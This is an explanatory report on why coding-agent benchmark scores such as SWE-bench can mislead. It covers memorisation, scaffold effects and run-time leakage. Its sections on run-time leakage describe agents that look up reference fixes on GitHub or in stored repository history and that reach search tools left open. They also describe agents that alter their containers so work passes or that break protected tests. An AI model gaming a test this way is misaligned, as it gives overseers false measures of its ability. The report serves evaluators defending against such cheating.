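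Even if the whole 17-point drop came from memorisation, resolve rates wouldn't be 17 points too high. An agent can search the repository, so knowing the file in advance often only saves it a few steps.

The researchers also gave models the code just before each changed section and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some changes are only a line long, and a good programmer might write the same line. The paper doesn't give a rate for new tasks to show how often that happens, so it isn't clear how much of the 31.6% is due to memorization.

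### Disguising the repository

You can also test for overlap by making what a model remembers less useful and seeing whether its score falls. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed the repository's files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. They then checked that the bug was still there and that previously passing tests still passed.

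| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini result isn't comparable with the others because it covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. The other three results suggest that familiarity with the tasks raises some models' scores more than others'. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4-mini grew from 26.0 points on the original tasks to 31.2 on the disguised ones.

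Most of the fall came from the new names, which lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Rewording the issue did not lower scores for two models and lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but it submitted the same patch both times.

The disguise could lower the models' scores even if they hadn't memorised the fixes. Programmers use names to understand what code is for, and even an experienced Django programmer would slow down if every class had an unfamiliar name. To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

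That control is too small to be conclusive. The model solved only about 19 of the 110 tasks, so a fall in the same proportion as on Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, a difference that chance could hide. The newer tasks also come from other repositories, many of them less famous, where the original names may not have helped much anyway. The fall of 6 to 11 points on Verified is best read as the combined effect of everything the models knew about its repositories, including the fixes.

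### Scores on tasks that should be nearly impossible

If the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found flawed were unsolvable from the issue text, a model that had not seen the tasks in training could score at most 83.6% on Verified. The best score that OpenAI cited in February 2026 was 80.9%, so the total alone was not suspicious. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs of contamination that OpenAI noticed.

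Claude Opus 5's later score of 97.0% implies that it solved at least 67 of the 82 flagged tasks, if Vals AI used all the original tasks and tests. Older systems had also solved many of them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that the ten best entries on the public leaderboard solved 449 different tasks between them. Only 418 tasks were unflagged, so these entries must have solved at least 31 of the flagged ones.

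There are several possible explanations, apart from answers that an agent finds during the test itself:

- **Memory.** The model has seen the required name or behaviour, either in the fix or in a later version of the library. GPT-5.2's reasoning about `edit_only` is direct evidence of this, although only for one task.
- **Guessing.** Programmers follow conventions. The Pylint tests that import `get_annotation` also import `get_visibility` from the same file, so a model that needs a name for a function that gets annotations may well choose the right one. To explain the Vals result by guessing alone, Claude Opus 5 would have had to guess correctly on about 82% of the flagged tasks.
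- **Overstated flaws.** OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which covers quite a range. The audited tasks were also ones that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so it may have solved some of them several times. A test can reject some correct fixes and still accept the one most programmers would write.

The third explanation probably accounts for a good part of the 67, because guessing right 82% of the time is implausible if the missing details are really arbitrary. Memory probably accounts for much of the rest. A score above 83.6% is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove contamination or show how much there is.

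New tasks with the same kind of flaw could help separate memory from guessing. SWE-rebench (2026) found that valid solutions to some tasks were failing because the tests called functions by particular names, so it started giving agents those names. An evaluator could withhold the names and run a model on such tasks created after its training ended, to measure how often it guesses correctly. If the model did far better on similarly flawed tasks in Verified, memory would be the likely reason.

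### Using tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a fix written after its training ended, so the operators of SWE-rebench keep collecting new tasks from GitHub and record when each issue and pull request was created. The leaderboard highlights any result that includes tasks created before the model's release. The operators run each model five times and use the same simple scaffold for most models.

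In the April 2026 version of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% on 57 tasks from February. GPT-5.2 scored 64.4%, and the open-weight GLM-5 scored 62.8%. One task is worth 1.75 points, so GLM-5 trailed the leader by less than one and a half tasks. GPT-5.4, which also scored 62.8%, has a version date of 5 March, so the February tasks already existed when it came out. Training usually ends some time before release, so GPT-5.4 may not have trained on those tasks, but the date doesn't rule out that it did.

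AI Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a later batch of 110 tasks from March to May 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models. The whole collection had grown to 860 tasks by June, according to Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026).

SWE-bench-Live, a similar project, uses an AI agent to set up the software environment for each new task, then runs the tests to check that the task works. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 1,319 SWE-bench-Live tasks from 93 repositories, compared with 12 repositories for the original SWE-bench. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports low resolve rates, especially on large codebases and on fixes that involve several files. Both lower scores for reasons unrelated to memorization.

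A batch of tasks that is clean for one model may be useless for testing a later one, whose training data could include those tasks. The test conditions can also change between batches. In February 2026, SWE-rebench removed worked examples from its prompt, dropped its 80-step limit and added the function names mentioned above. A model's score from that February therefore can't be compared directly with an older model's score from 2025, even though both come from the same leaderboard.

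### Why the age of a task reveals little

If overlap raised scores, systems might do best on the oldest tasks in Verified, which have had the most time to spread. *Coding Agents Have Converged* looked for this and found no detectable effect. The correlation between the year of a task's pull request and the share of the top ten systems that solved it was −0.069, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to +0.012. The negative sign is consistent with contamination, since newer tasks had slightly lower solve rates, but a correlation this small accounts for about half a percent of the variation.

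This is weak evidence against contamination, because the comparison has no group of tasks that the models couldn't have seen. SWE-bench came out in 2023, well before the leading systems, so even the newest fixes in Verified had been public long enough to end up in their training data. A fix from 2015 and one from 2022 may have had much the same exposure.

A fix's age is also a poor guide to how often it appears in training data. A recent fix to a popular part of Django may have more copies online than an old fix to an obscure part of another library. The date is much more useful when it falls after a model's training cutoff.

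### Comparing two models on old and new tasks

A fall in score from old tasks to new ones could mean that the model had memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder. Comparing two models can help, because harder tasks should lower both scores. If A and B are the models, calculate

(A on old − B on old) − (A on new − B on new).

This is known as a difference-in-differences. It estimates how much more A gained from the old tasks than B did.

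Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025, and two of them were versions of DeepSeek-V3:

| Model | Verified | New tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Lead of the March version, in points | 4.5 | −0.6 | 5.1 |

The March version's lead on Verified disappeared on the new tasks. The 5.1-point result is what you would expect if the March version had seen more of Verified, or more training tasks like those in Verified. The combined standard error is about 1.9 points, which covers variation in scores between runs but not variation due to which tasks happened to appear in March and April.

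The calculation assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That is roughly plausible for models with similar scores, but not for models that are far apart. Llama-4-Scout, another of the seven, scored 8.8% on Verified and 5.3% on the new tasks. Compared with Scout, the March version of DeepSeek appears to have gained 14.9 points from the old tasks. But Scout could not have fallen by 18.4 points, as DeepSeek did, because it started at only 8.8%.

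Odds, the number of solved tasks for each unsolved one, are less sensitive to this. DeepSeek's odds fell from 0.66 to 0.27, a factor of 2.4, and Scout's fell from 0.096 to 0.056, a factor of 1.7. DeepSeek still lost more, but the two declines are much closer in size than the drops of 18.4 and 3.5 points. The odds for the December version of DeepSeek fell by a factor of 1.9.

Comparing two models with similar scores can also mislead you if they are good at different things. In this invented example, neither model has seen any of the tasks. Model A is better at routine fixes and model B is better at hard ones, and the new benchmark has more hard tasks.

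| | Model A | Model B | Share of old tasks | Share of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks solved | 90% | 82% | 80% | 40% |
| Hard tasks solved | 40% | 52% | 20% | 60% |
| Score on old tasks | 80% | 76% | | |
| Score on new tasks | 60% | 64% | | |

A leads by 4 points on the old tasks and trails by 4 on the new ones, so the calculation gives 8 points. Someone who relied on this result would wrongly conclude that A was contaminated, when only the mix of tasks had changed.

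Evaluators can fix this by doing the calculation separately for routine and hard tasks, which here gives zero for both. They can sort real tasks by the size of the reference patch or by how long a developer would need. They shouldn't sort them by how many models solved them, because a memorised task would then look easy.

The method also needs the same scaffold, settings and number of attempts on both sets of tasks, and new tasks that neither model could have seen. If A had trained on the new tasks as well, its advantage would appear in both halves of the calculation and partly cancel out.

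### When the benchmark has shaped the training or the scaffold

A model can do worse on new tasks without having seen any answers, because its developer trained it to do well on one kind of task. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined seven public models that other groups had fine-tuned on records of agents resolving issues, including DeepSWE-Preview and Skywork-SWE. They made new tasks from Django's code that required the model to write a missing method, write the second half of one, or repair a broken one. Fine-tuning for SWE-bench improved results on these tasks little or not at all, even though Django accounts for a large share of the benchmark.

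This shows that a higher SWE-bench score needn't mean a model is a better programmer in general, but not that the score is false. The researchers ran their Django tasks without an agent scaffold, and much of what this fine-tuning teaches may be how to search a repository, use tools and recover from errors. Even large improvements in those skills wouldn't show up when a model writes one method from a prompt. The researchers' own fine-tuning had similarly narrow effects, as a model trained on one of the Django task types did not improve on the others.

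Shibaev and colleagues could compare each fine-tuned model with the model it started from because the weights were open. Outside researchers usually can't do this with proprietary models, so the lack of similar findings about those models is not evidence that they generalise better.

Scaffold tuning can raise a published score through luck alone. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, runs each on Verified once and publishes the best result. For the March version of DeepSeek-V3, the standard error over five runs was 0.35 points, so single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The best of ten such runs will be about 1.2 points above the average. Prompts that fit the test tasks can add more, and that part of the gain will remain when the prompts are rerun on the same tasks.

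A fair way to tune a scaffold is to use one set of tasks for choosing the prompt and another for the published score. If you suspect that a team didn't do this, you can run the model in a different scaffold on both old and new tasks. If the score drops less from old to new tasks than it did with the original scaffold, that scaffold was probably part of the problem. If the drop is the same, the model or the difficulty of the tasks may explain it.

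### Private tasks and what developers disclose

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by writing tasks from scratch and keeping them private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 new change requests that working engineers wrote for real codebases; 76 of the requests remain unpublished. In the first results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 scored between 32% and 34%.

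The difference between these figures and a model's score on Verified is not a measure of contamination. The tasks here are much larger, with a median reference solution of 471 changed lines, and the grader gives partial credit. Pigott also selected the final tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models, which lowers the scores of whichever models were used in the selection.

Evaluators can keep tasks private more easily with an open-weight model, because they can run it on a machine with no connection to its developer. Testing a proprietary model means sending the tasks to its developer and trusting that company not to train on them. For public tasks, OpenAI recommends two measures, both of which rely on other people's cooperation. One is protecting the files with a password, and the other is including canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that developers can search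 for when they filter training data.

Developers know more about their training data than outsiders can find out, and they have started to disclose a little of what they know. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, quotes a note to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic said that its memorisation checks for Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

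A general warning like this doesn't help much with a comparison, because it doesn't show how many points leakage could account for. Ganhotra wants developers to publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For comparing two systems, a list of the tasks each developer flagged would be most useful, because you could then remove every task on either list from both scores. If you removed only the tasks that each system's own developer flagged, the two systems would be scored on different tasks, and a developer that checked less carefully would keep more of any advantage from leakage.

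## Check whether the agent could reach the answers during the test

Run-time leakage occurs when an agent finds a fix during the test, which can happen even if its model never saw the fix in training. Using tasks newer than the model doesn't prevent this, because the fix may already exist when the test is run.

Every task in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro is a problem that somebody has already solved. An agent with internet access can look up the fix in the same sources that can put it into training data, such as GitHub and later releases of the library. The fix may also be inside the agent's container. An evaluator who resets the files to the day of the bug report can leave later changes, including the fix, in the repository's history.

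Sometimes the agent can also tell from the container that a fix exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The installed copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug, and it went looking for the answer.

### How much open access adds to a score

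Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference patches word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of the 351. The other 114 account for up to 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark. The true effect may be smaller, because a second attempt can fail by chance, and the model may also solve tasks it failed the first time.

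In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures when they blocked leakage, and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so leakage probably explains most of the 186. The net loss of 171 tasks would be 23.4 points if the test covered all 731 tasks.

These losses would matter less if every model had them, but they vary a lot. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a model called Composer 2.5. Cursor tested several models with its standard setup and again with the repository history sealed and the internet restricted. These are four of its results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a 300-task benchmark covering several programming languages:

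| Model and reasoning effort | Standard | Restricted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The restrictions reverse the order of the bottom three. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer from 74.7% to 54.0%. Composer's standard score is 1.7 points above Opus 4.8's restricted score, but Composer trails by 19 points when both are restricted. Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, but its own model, Composer, had the largest fall on Pro, so Cursor doesn't seem to have biased the test in its favour.

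Older models looked up fewer answers. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs of five models that had attempted 498 Verified tasks with internet access. Only o3 had solved any by reading newer code, and it had done so on two tasks. CAISI's search may have missed some cases, but the later figures are much higher. Comparing an older model with a newer one is therefore misleading even if both had open access, because the newer one probably gained more from it. CAISI also writes in its *Background* to the investigation that a loophole effectively penalises models that keep to the intent of the task.

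### Copied fixes and inflated scores

The number of fixes a model copied is a poor estimate of how many points it gained by copying. Cursor's AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 400 tasks. Under the restrictions, the model solved only about 103 fewer tasks. In Dan and colleagues' case, the model failed about a third of the tasks it had copied when it could no longer copy. Both models could apparently have solved most of these tasks without copying.

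Network access may add almost nothing to the score of a model that already scores near the maximum. With the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 attempts on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of the benchmark, contacted code hosts, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. With the network closed, the same model failed only four tasks, so open access could have added at most 0.6 points to its score.

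Even without web access, an agent can find answers in stored repository history. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that later repository history left in SWE-Bench Pro's public containers inflated the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%.

The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Jain notes that attempts to find the answer became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues found that it helped to give Claude models a target such as 50 or more tool calls, which could also encourage an agent to explore the history. So you can't subtract a drop measured in one setup from a score produced in another.

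*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models in one scaffold on the 300 Multilingual tasks, before and after removing later changes from the stored repository history. The software that built the containers had already removed them from Python repositories, but not from those in other languages. After the cleanup, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, the open-weight Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0, and no model's score rose. Each model ran only once per condition, so the 2.0-point fall, a difference of six tasks, could be chance.

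### Closing the network and the history

The strictest network rule lets the container contact only the model. Dan and colleagues apply it while the agent works, then reopen the network because grading 32 of the tasks requires downloads.

Other evaluators block particular sites. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, blocked five GitHub addresses for the runs described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and warned that more powerful models might find ways around its countermeasures. Cursor instead permits only package registries, the services from which programmers install libraries, so it doesn't have to list every site that hosts the answer. An agent can still get answers from a registry. In CAISI's tests, o3 sometimes installed a newer release of the library and read the fix there.

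CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The main drawback is that agents can't install extra software, which was the most common use of the internet in CAISI's logs. They also can't open links or images that an issue refers to. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts that loss because it considers the leakage risk worse. Installing each task's dependencies in advance avoids much of the software problem, but agents still can't open the links or images.

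Epoch AI removes all repository history after the original issue. Cursor and CAIS give the agent a repository with a single commit and restore the full history for grading. A single commit is easier to check, but the agent loses the record of why earlier programmers wrote the code as they did.

That record can also contain an answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) includes a case from bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report hinted that an old fault had returned. The agent had access to the full history, so it searched for the original fix, found a matching change and followed it almost line for line. If that change came before the bug report, Epoch's method would have kept it. A maintainer could also have found it, so it isn't obvious that an evaluator should remove it.

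Fixing a benchmark doesn't update the copies that evaluators have already downloaded. SWE-bench's maintainers had removed later Git history from their containers, but Cursor's copies predated the change. CAIS warned that the official SWE-Bench Pro containers in Harbor, the software it used to run the tests, might still be unpatched. A report should therefore name the benchmark and state that someone checked the containers.

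### Grading in a fresh container

Besides the project's code, an agent can change other parts of its container, such as installed software. Those changes can affect the verdict if the grader runs in the same container. Dan and colleagues save the agent's work as a patch, apply it to a new copy of the container and run the tests there, so no other changes carry over.

Grading in a new container is more important when the network is closed. Some agents that couldn't download a package altered the environment to make up for it, and their solutions passed in the original container but failed in the new one. The extra grading takes computing time, and evaluators still have to inspect the patch for similar workarounds.

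This method is hard to use with some benchmarks. Terminal-Bench grades in place, as Gupta and colleagues note, and for many of its tasks the state of the container is the work being graded. Evaluators of such tasks have to rely more on network limits and logs.

### Reading the logs

CAISI uses AI models to search its logs for cheating and has people check the results. The AI reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the reference patch and examples of what to flag. Published logs also let outsiders check the test conditions. CAISI learned from other evaluators' logs that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline, while CAISI had been running it online. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify which to use.

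When only the patches are available, an evaluator can count how many match the reference patch exactly. SWE-bench (2025) did this for its leaderboards. Excluding one outlier, entries on Verified matched on 6.7% of tasks on average and 13% at most. The maintainers plan to question any entry above 20%. The outlier matched on 78.7%, apparently because its file included reference patches for tasks outside Verified. Its rate on the 500 tasks that counted was 3.2%.

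An exact match can also come from memory or from a short, obvious fix, and an agent that rewords a copied fix won't produce one. This check is good at catching word-for-word copying, like the 351 cases on SWE-Bench Pro, but a low match rate doesn't rule out copying.

Evaluators also must decide how to score a pass when the log shows that the agent looked up the answer. Counting it as a failure is simple but can make the score far too low. If Cursor had failed every Opus 4.8 pass that its auditor flagged, the model would have scored about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with the 73.0% it scored under restrictions. Rerunning the task without access to the answer gives a much better estimate.

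The policy in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* is also a problem because two agents could behave identically and get different scores, depending on their scaffolds' settings. Where a scaffold's settings allowed it, the researchers disabled history lookups, so the agent could still solve the task another way. Otherwise, they counted any successful attempt with a history lookup in its log as a failure.

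### Scaffolds with their own web tools

A native scaffold, built by the model's own developer, often includes web search. If the search tool runs outside the test container, the container's network limits may not affect it. In Claude Code, for example, the sandbox restricts the commands that the agent runs, but the built-in web tools follow separate permission rules (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, therefore blocked code hosts and search engines and also switched off Claude Code's web tools.

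Disabling an agent's web search tool may not stop it from searching. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) disabled web search in Codex and restricted its network connections, but a second search tool remained available through Codex's app connections. The researchers found attempts to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs. These runs were spread across five complete passes through a set of tasks, and the researchers discarded all five passes because they couldn't afford to repeat them. A reader who knew only the settings would have assumed there were no such attempts.

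A minimal common scaffold that provides only a command line gives an agent fewer routes to the answers, but it isn't safe by default. CAIS points out that an agent can reach the web and the stored history from the command line. An evaluator who compares a proprietary model in its native scaffold with an open-weight model in a minimal one may block the container's network for both but forget the native scaffold's own tools. A proprietary model also needs a connection to its developer, so someone has to confirm that no search tool is working at the developer's end.

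### When open access is the right test

On old public tasks, web access lets an agent look up the merged fix, which it couldn't do for a new bug because nobody has written the fix yet. Blocking web access prevents this, but it also removes documentation and discussions that programmers routinely search for and that the agent would have in real work.

The first distortion seems much larger for these benchmarks. Opus 4.6 scored less than a point lower on both of Cursor's benchmarks without most of its internet access, which suggests that the tasks rarely require it. This is only one model, and it could still install packages, but scores fell many times more for models that had copied fixes.

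Giving agents web access makes more sense when the answers aren't published. Cursor prefers tasks from non-public repositories because agents can then use their tools as they would at work. A company choosing a coding tool could likewise test products on bugs from its own code, with web search left on, to learn how well each system performs as a whole. Some tasks also need the web, so a test without it wouldn't measure how well agents do them.

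When a system has network access during a test on old public tasks, its score measures how often it produces a passing patch when it may be able to reach the answer. If only one of two systems had this access, the gap between their scores is not evidence of which is better at fixing bugs. Both systems need to be run without access to the answers. Giving the second system network access as well wouldn't make the comparison valid, because the two may use it differently.

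## Separate the model from the scaffold

Two agents can be tested on the same tasks, without access to the answers, and still run in different scaffolds. Comparing the underlying models then requires estimating how much of the score gap comes from the scaffold. Published estimates range from under one point to about thirty.

### What a scaffold changes during a task

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, the loop that keeps it going, the actions it can take, where its work is stored, and how the results are checked. Even an agent fixing Django's username bug depends on most of these.

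The scaffold supplies the agent's starting prompt. Epoch AI's prompt gives the model its token budget and tells it not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a method as part of a sound fix, and the hidden tests would fail because they use the old name.

Next, the agent has to find the validator. In mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold from the SWE-bench team, the only tool is a command line, so the model searches with shell commands. The older SWE-agent has dedicated tools, such as a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks code for errors. More tools can help, but only if the model can use them. When Brand and Denain ran models with SWE-agent's tools in 2025, some models often called the tools incorrectly, and those attempts failed. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in that setup, while its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless, which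 takes the model through a fixed series of steps.

Small details of an editing tool can matter too. If a model misquotes a line it wants to replace, the scaffold may return only an error. Meta's Confucius Code Agent shows the model the closest match in the file and how it differs from the request. In *Confucius Code Agent*, Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the agent's refined tools with simple ones on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 51.0% with the refined tools and 44.0% with the simple ones.

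The conversation grows with every command and its output, and a model can only read so much at once. When the history gets too long, mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt, while Claude Code and OpenCode shorten it and continue. Confucius makes a separate model call to summarise the goals, decisions, errors and remaining work. Its context management raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 42.0% to 48.6% on the 100 tasks, but Sonnet 4.5's only from 51.0% to 51.6%. The full benefit is probably larger, because the researchers used only tasks the agent could also finish without context management. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could read only 20,000 tokens at a time.

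After making an edit, the agent should test it and try again if the test fails. Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task, with the scaffold, programming language and length of the attempt held constant. Some of that increase may be because tests are easier to run on easier tasks. A scaffold can also interfere with testing. By default, mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds, which is too short for many test suites.

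Finally, scaffolds differ in how they end an attempt. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With either model, Goose and OpenCode gave up on 15 to 20 tasks, while OpenHands-SDK gave up on at most three. But OpenHands-SDK accepted wrong solutions on six tasks with one model and eight with the other, which Goose and OpenCode never did.

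### Large differences in public, smaller ones in controlled tests

*Coding Agents Have Converged* grouped the public submissions to SWE-bench Verified by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. The range was 19.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 15.6 for GPT-4o. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard, which used various models, spanned only 8.8 points.

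Dan and colleagues found much smaller differences when they ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. One scaffold was mini-SWE-agent. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
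| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

They also calculated how much of the variance in pass or fail each factor explained. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. It would be easy to conclude from the last figure that scaffolds hardly matter. But it is a share of the variation between single attempts, and even a large difference in scores explains little of that. If half the attempts use a scaffold with resolve rate a and half use one with resolve rate b, and p is the average of the two, the scaffold explains

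((a − b) / 2)² / (p × (1 − p))

of the variance. For Inkling in OpenCode and Pi, this is 0.0375² / (0.8785 × 0.1215), or about 1.3%. So a gap of 7.5 points, enough to reorder many leaderboards, explains just over 1% of the variance. It's more useful to compare the shares with each other: the model explained about nine times as much as the scaffold.

Vats and Golev found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48% and 50% in their three scaffolds, and MiniMax M2.5 scored between 38% and 46%. With 50 tasks, 8 points is only four tasks. They also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same prompt, which removed one of the ways scaffolds normally differ.

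Their scaffolds differed much more in token use. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose about 28,000, a 40-fold difference. Goose's figure looks too low, though. It works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, and a scaffold normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far every turn. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out text that it sent more than once.

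Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices, with a separate price for cached input. For some models, the most expensive of their three scaffolds cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for one model it cost three to four times as much. Using more tokens doesn't necessarily raise the score. Vats and Golev cite a Terminal-Bench 2.0 result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in a scaffold that used 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in one that used 256.9 million.

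Liu and Han's study is the most informative of these because they also reran the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and no scaffold was consistently best. They also ran four of the models on a set of 445 Verified tasks, which gives 12 comparisons between pairs of scaffolds. They could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of those comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the pass/fail result on 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

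Large differences can still appear in controlled tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with three other scaffolds, using four models and 58 test cases. None of the 12 switches away from mini-SWE-agent raised a model's score. GPT-5.6 did equally well in mini-SWE-agent and the OpenHands SDK, but GLM-5.3-Flash lost 29.3 points, or 17 cases, when it moved from mini-SWE-agent to OpenAI's Codex CLI. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke protected tests far more often in each of the other three scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent.

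### Why the public range is so wide

Much of the 29.8-point range probably comes from differences that a controlled test would remove. A scaffold listed as epam-ai-run had three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The scaffold and model names were the same each time, but the scores spanned 116 tasks, compared with 149 across all nine scaffolds. The team may have improved the scaffold between submissions, allowed more attempts or switched to a newer version of the model. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* found that submissions didn't label model versions consistently.

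The scaffolds on the public leaderboard also range, by SWE-bench's description, from simple loops to systems that produce several solutions and review them. Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task for every combination, so extra attempts couldn't widen the spread in their experiment.

Newer models may also need less help from a scaffold. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into models. A scaffold that supplies those skills then has less to add. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that context management helped Sonnet 4 more than Sonnet 4.5. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant improvement with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled. But Inkling and GLM-5.3-Flash are new models that don't follow the trend.

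High scores leave less room for scaffolds to differ. GLM-5.3 solved about 96% of the V2 tasks, so no scaffold could have raised its score by more than four or five points. On the benchmark's 51 hardest tasks, the spread between scaffolds was 2 points for GLM-5.3, 8 for Kimi K3 and 22 (11 tasks) for Inkling. Saturation therefore hid some of the scaffold effect in the full results. Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks were far from saturated for most of their models, and some differences between scaffolds were also large, but the better scaffold varied by model. Averaged over the seven models, no two scaffolds were more than 1.5 points apart.

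Some large differences between scaffolds come from how they are connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe another study in which five scaffolds ran the same model and their scores differed by 27.4 points. One of the scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so the lower score alone would have made it look very poor.

The controlled tests suggest that, for current models in well-maintained scaffolds, changing the scaffold usually moves a score by zero to eight points. A gap of less than eight points between scores from different scaffolds therefore doesn't show which model is better. A larger gap is better evidence, but a model that works badly with its scaffold can lose thirty points, so it's still worth testing each model in a second scaffold.

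### Why you can't correct for the scaffold

If one scaffold were always worth six points more than another, you could subtract six points and compare the models. For this to work, the advantage has to be the same for every model. The difference between a scaffold's advantage with one model and with another is called the interaction:

(scaffold 1 − scaffold 2, with model A) − (scaffold 1 − scaffold 2, with model B).

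In the public submissions, epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 51 more when both used Claude Sonnet 4. The interaction between scaffold and model is 95 − 51 = 44 tasks, or 8.8 points. Adding the 95-task lead to Sonnet 4's score in SWE-agent would overestimate its score in epam-ai-run by 44 tasks, which is as large as the whole spread of the top thirty submissions.

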